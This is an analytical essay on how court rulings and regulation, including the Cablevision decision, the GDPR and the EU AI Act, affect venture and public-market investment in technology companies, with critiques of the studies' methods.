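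Lerner and Rafert's main estimate uses cloud companies' share of all venture investment in information technology. Using a share makes sense because the financial crisis hit venture funding in general soon after the ruling. The share rose 2.57 percentage points more in the US than in the EU, which they convert into about $730 million in additional investment. Controlling for economic growth and broadband subscriptions gives $728 million. When they compared dollar amounts instead, with other venture investment as a control, the gain was $1.2 billion to $1.3 billion. They report that the result also holds for logarithms, which compare growth rates, but give no figures.

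American cloud investment rose by $537 million over the ten quarters, which is less than even the lower estimate of the ruling's effect, $728 million. The estimates therefore imply that investment would have fallen without the ruling, by about 15% if the effect was $728 million and by more than half if it was $1.3 billion. A 15% fall is plausible in a financial crisis, but a fall of more than half is hard to believe for such a young and fast-growing industry, so the lower estimate is the better one to use.

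Other tests support the conclusion that the ruling had some effect. Investment rose significantly in companies that store customers' files, but not in those that sell finished software, which faced little legal risk from film studios. Investment in cloud companies also rose more in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, where the ruling binds federal trial courts, than in the rest of the country.

The test on internet companies in general is less reassuring. Their share of American investment fell by 8.5 percentage points relative to Europe, although the ruling should not have affected them. The drop is only weakly significant, but it is more than three times the size of the cloud effect and in the opposite direction. American and European funding can evidently diverge by that much for reasons unrelated to copyright.

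### French and German courts

Courts in France and Germany ruled less favorably on online video recorders. In November 2008 a Paris court ruled against a service called Wizzgo, which then closed. German courts began ruling on two similar services in 2006 and left the services' legal position uncertain for years. Lerner and Rafert estimate that these decisions lowered cloud investment, relative to the rest of the EU, by $2.0 million a quarter in France and $0.5 million a quarter in Germany.

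However, the researchers' data show no venture investment in French or German cloud companies in the years before the rulings. French investment then rose from zero to $450,000 a quarter. This rise counts as a decline only because investment elsewhere in the EU rose by more. German investment was still zero at the end of 2008. Any European country without cloud startups would have shown the same apparent effect, whatever its courts decided, so these comparisons add almost nothing to the American evidence.

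Intellectual Property Watch's *Less Copyright Liability Found To Boost Cloud Computing Investment* (2011) reported that the Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Microsoft, funded the first version of this research. The association helped pay for the 2015 version as well. Its members benefit when courts limit copyright liability. Google also paid for the 2011 survey of angel investors. But Lerner and Rafert published enough detail for a sceptical reader to find the weak points.

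The study measures deterrence in one industry exposed to copyright lawsuits, not in venture investment as a whole. Cloud companies' share of funding would have risen even if all the extra money had come from other software startups. The study also does not separate cloud companies that were careless about copyright from careful ones that feared being sued anyway.

### Early studies of the EU's privacy law

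The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts how companies collect and use personal data, with fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and began enforcing it on May 25, 2018. It is a useful precedent for the AI Act because both laws cover foreign companies that serve Europeans, and both were public long before companies had to comply.

The first estimates came from *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018), which compared European and American deals from July 2017 to September 2018. After GDPR took effect in May 2018, European startups closed 17.6% fewer deals a week relative to American ones and raised 39.6% less in an average deal. Together, these figures would mean that the total raised had roughly halved. The economists also estimated that young companies would create between 3,604 and 29,819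 fewer jobs, a range too wide to be very informative.

The study's data covered only about four months after enforcement began, most of them in summer. Databases also keep adding deals long after they happen. If European deals take longer to appear than American ones, the latest months will always look worse for Europe.

The 2021 journal version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, added a comparison with the rest of the world. The economists again found a fall in venture investment, especially for companies that were newer, depended on data or sold to consumers. This pattern is what one would expect if the law caused the fall, since a consumer app that collects personal data is more exposed to the GDPR than a maker of factory sensors.

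Some of the money seems to have moved to other startups. According to *Academic report*, a news item from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, investment in European startups fell by 36% after the GDPR, but investment in privacy and data security startups rose by 50%. These startups are a small part of the market, so the rise cannot have made up for the general fall. The rise still shows that a law can make some companies more attractive to investors, as the Dutch investor Herman Kienhuis argued about the AI Act.

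### American investors in Europe

Three of the economists' later findings concern investors' nationality, which matters because European startups rely heavily on American money. The findings appear in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper that uses 97,717 deals from 2014 to 2019. The economists classified each deal by where its lead investor was based, since the lead investor usually puts in the most money and does most of the due diligence. The table shows their regression results converted into percentages.

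| Estimated fall in EU deals after May 2018, relative to the US | Led by a US investor | Led by an EU investor |
|---|---|---|
| Number of deals | 21% | 13% |
| Amount invested | 13% | 4.5% |
| Deals in data-related companies | 25% | 14% |
| Deals in other companies | 15% | 9% |
| Deals in companies that had raised no money before April 2016 | 23% | 14% |
| Repeat deals by an earlier lead investor | 16% | 9% |

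The estimates for EU investors in the first two rows are only weakly significant. American investors pulled back more, which the economists attribute to the difficulty of judging a foreign legal risk from a distance. An investor in Berlin can more easily find out whether a startup's consent forms will satisfy a German regulator than one in California. Repeat investors, who already knew the company, pulled back less. The average distance between a European startup and its lead investor shrank by 14%.

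Comparing data-related companies with others helps to separate the GDPR's effect from that of other events in 2018. American-led deals fell by 15% even in companies that did not depend on data. The law may have put Americans off European technology in general, or something unrelated may have made Europe less attractive. If the cause was unrelated, the GDPR itself would have reduced American-led deals in data-related companies by about 12%, roughly half the 25% fall in the table.

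Several events could be that unrelated cause. In January 2018, five months before the GDPR took effect, the US cut its corporate tax rate from 35% to 21%, which made American companies more valuable. The economists also count Britain as part of the EU, because the GDPR applied there, so their estimates include any effect of Brexit on American investors.

A revised version of the paper (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) handles this problem better by using a triple-difference design, which adds a comparison between industries that depend heavily on personal data and industries that do not. This removes the effect of anything that hit all European startups equally, such as a tax cut in America. In the European industries that depend heavily on personal data, rounds with American investors but no European ones fell by 19.2%. This estimate comes closest to measuring how much the law deterred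 legally risky projects, though the law may also have discouraged careful companies along with careless ones.

All of these estimates could be too large if the GDPR led investors to move money from European startups to American ones. A $10 million shift would lower European investment by $10 million and raise American investment by $10 million, so the measured difference would be $20 million. According to NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), American investors' monthly deals in European companies fell from around 80 in 2014 to around 50 after the GDPR's rollout, while their deals at home rose from about 200 to about 350. Part of Europe's relative decline therefore came from growth in American investment.

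American investors who kept investing in Europe became more likely to join rounds led by a European investor. The size of this change is unclear. The 2025 paper reports the rise in joint US-EU deals as 37% in one place and 37 percentage points in another. Neither figure fits the coefficient in the paper's table, which implies an increase of at most about eight percentage points in the probability of a joint deal. An increase is plausible because a local partner can check a startup's compliance more easily.

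### When investors reacted

The text of the GDPR was public from April 2016, and everyone knew when enforcement would begin. A fund that expects to hold a startup's shares for seven or eight years should have cut its offers immediately, but the economists found no significant change until enforcement began in May 2018. Either investors paid little attention to a legal risk until it was close, or they could not estimate it earlier. Google, Facebook and Apple, on whose services many startups rely, announced their own compliance rules only around the enforcement date.

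The reaction also faded, with deals involving American investors down by as much as 26% in the first ten months but only about 15% at the end of 2019. Investors seem to have adjusted as lawyers and founders learned what the law required. This suggests that much of the early fall came from temporary uncertainty rather than the permanent cost of compliance.

Lobbyists and think tanks often quote the larger number. ITIF's *GDPR Reduced EU VC Investment in Technology 26 Percent* (2025), a commentary from a Washington think tank, says venture investment in European technology has fallen by 26% relative to the US since the law, and puts the transatlantic gap from 2015 to 2024 at $1.21 trillion. The GDPR can explain very little of that gap. Jia and colleagues estimate that it cost Europe about $1.6 billion a year in deals with American investors. At that rate, the loss from May 2018 to the end of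 2024 would be roughly $10 billion, less than 1% of the gap.

### The AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. The number of new AI startups in the EU fell significantly relative to the US after the proposal, according to a difference-in-differences comparison using records of more than 55,000 AI startups in the Crunchbase database from 2005 to 2023. The GDPR had only a slight and temporary effect on the same measure.

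The boom that followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a likelier explanation for at least part of the fall than the proposed Act. The boom favoured the US because the leading developers were there. It would be surprising if founders had reacted more strongly to a proposal than to a law in force, since investors seem to have ignored the finished GDPR for two years. The records also end before the Act became law.

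The comparison covers all AI startups, although the Act puts heavy duties only on some. It therefore measures whether people founded fewer AI companies, not whether they avoided risky uses. A better test would compare high-risk European startups, such as those selling hiring software, with low-risk ones in the same countries. Most of the venture firms in appliedAI's survey said they would favour the low-risk group, and the records could show whether they did.

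Medical AI is a good place to look for such a shift, since the Act treats many medical devices as high-risk. *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (Graham and Nur Akcan, 2026) examined approvals of AI devices, patent filings and venture funding over six years and found no sustained, statistically significant change after the announcement. The one exception was in the OECD data, which showed different averages for EU and non-EU countries.

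This is some evidence against a large effect on risky projects, but it does not rule out a moderate one. Devices approved in 2022 had usually received their funding years earlier. Medical investors are also used to strict regulation, so another law may bother them less than it would bother chatbot investors.

*Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026), a broader paper from the London School of Economics, supports the view that regulation matters little. Tomić and Dragičević used data on 33 countries from 2005 to 2023 to study why European countries spend a smaller share of their income on research than the US does. They attribute 1.7% of the gap to regulation, with a margin of error that includes zero. Fragmented capital markets, the mix of industries and public research spending each explain a third or more, and a shortage of venture capital explains 12%.

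The study behind the 1.7% figure measured regulation with an OECD index of rules that restrict competition in product markets, such as barriers to entry, so the figure does not describe the AI Act or the GDPR. A country could score well on that index and still have strict laws on data and AI. Research spending also includes spending by universities and large companies, so the result concerns national research, not venture investors' willingness to back risky projects.

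For the AI Act, the study compared patent applications in Europe and the US. In 2021, Europe's applications for core AI technology were 98% above their average for the previous five years, while US applications were 79% above theirs. But the Act was proposed that year, and inventors had done much of the research behind those patents before the proposal was published.

They also found that the number of European patents in privacy technology grew by 23% after the GDPR, compared with 47% for American patents. Among patents with inventors or applicants from several countries, which tend to be more valuable, European patents grew faster, by 71% compared with 44%. This fits the rise in funding for security startups, since a strict privacy law creates customers for privacy technology.

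### European AI funding in 2025

Recent totals seem inconsistent with investors generally withdrawing from European AI. S&P Global (2026) reports that private equity and venture capital firms based in the EU invested $6.8 billion in local AI companies in 2025, 83.3% more than in 2024. The number of deals fell from 438 to 392, so the average deal doubled from about $8.5 million to $17 million.

A few companies account for much of the rise. The French developer Mistral raised $1.99 billion in a single round, and the German defence company Helsing raised $695 million. If the total includes both rounds in full, the remaining investment grew by only about 11%. The pattern extends beyond Europe. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) puts very large deals at about 73% of the value of AI investment worldwide. In such a market, the number of deals is a better guide than the total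 invested to a typical founder's chance of raising money.

A 10% fall in deals would be consistent with the law deterring small startups, which can least afford lawyers, but also with investors concentrating on a few obvious winners. A partner at the consulting firm Arthur D. Little attributed the larger deals to a maturing European market in which AI companies are growing larger and more valuable. The figures cover AI companies of all kinds and have no comparison group, so they cannot show whether funds avoided high-risk products. The Act's rules for high-risk systems did not yet apply in 2025, so any effect that year would have come from anticipation of them.

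EU-based firms also invested $6.21 billion in American AI companies in 2025, almost as much as they did at home. The AI Act applies to American companies that sell in Europe, and investors had good commercial reasons to want shares in American developers, so they were not necessarily trying to escape European law.

### Share prices and legal news

Share prices respond to a ruling within minutes, whereas funding data take months. An event study attributes to the news any movement in a company's share price that the wider market doesn't explain, as in the estimate of what Proposition 22 was worth to Uber. Lerner and Rafert used this method on 25 listed companies with cloud businesses. Over the two days around the 2008 Cablevision ruling, the shares rose 1.2% to 1.4% more than expected. They had fallen by about half a percent after the 2007 trial ruling, a change too small to be conclusive.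 The change was probably small because lawyers had expected that decision.

The gain of 1.2% to 1.4% seems small compared with the venture estimate, which implies that the ruling raised cloud investment by about 65% over what it would otherwise have been. Some difference is to be expected, because Amazon and other listed companies earned most of their money from other businesses and could afford lawsuits. But the size of the gap is another reason to suspect that $728 million is too high.

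The GDPR had a similar effect on listed companies. In the week enforcement began, exposed American companies lost 0.7% to 1.1% of their market value relative to unexposed ones. They then increased their investment more than the unexposed companies did, while young European startups found it harder to raise money. This supports the common complaint that privacy law favours large companies, which can pay for compliance out of revenue.

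Few event studies examine AI laws or AI copyright rulings, and the available share prices are poorly suited to them. The leading specialist developers were private until Anthropic listed in late 2026. The listed developers are so large that the effect of most legal news is hard to separate from the ordinary movement of their shares. Suppose a company is worth $2 trillion and its shares typically move by 1.5% a day. A law that costs it $5 billion would lower the price by 0.25%, which is too little to detect. The cost would have to approach $60 billion, or 3%, to stand out.

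As with Uber's vote, share prices react only to the part of the news that investors didn't expect. Suppose investors expect a bill to cost a company 5% of its value and think there is an 80% chance that the governor will sign it. The shares will already have fallen by 4%. If the governor signs, they fall by about 1% more, and a researcher who overlooks the earlier fall will conclude that the law costs only 1%. If the governor vetoes the bill, they rise by about 4%. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive models. To estimate the bill's cost from price changes that day, a researcher would need to know how likely investors had thought a veto was.

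Difference-in-differences does not work well for California's bills either, because their coverage depends on the size of the model or developer, not where the developer is located. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. SB 53, which California passed in 2025, puts its strictest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Startups in California and Texas would therefore be mostly exempt, and there are too few companies above the thresholds for a statistical comparison.

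Copyright rulings have a similar problem. Judges Alsup and Chhabria issued their fair-use decisions within two days of each other in June 2025, so daily share prices cannot cleanly separate their effects. Lerner and Rafert's comparison between New York and the rest of the country would be hard to repeat for the Third Circuit's ruling against Ross. That ruling binds courts in only three states, but one of them is Delaware, where most venture-backed American startups are incorporated and where a copyright owner can sue them wherever they have their offices. A startup in San Francisco may be nearly as exposed to the ruling as one in Philadelphia, which would leave the researcher without an unaffected group.
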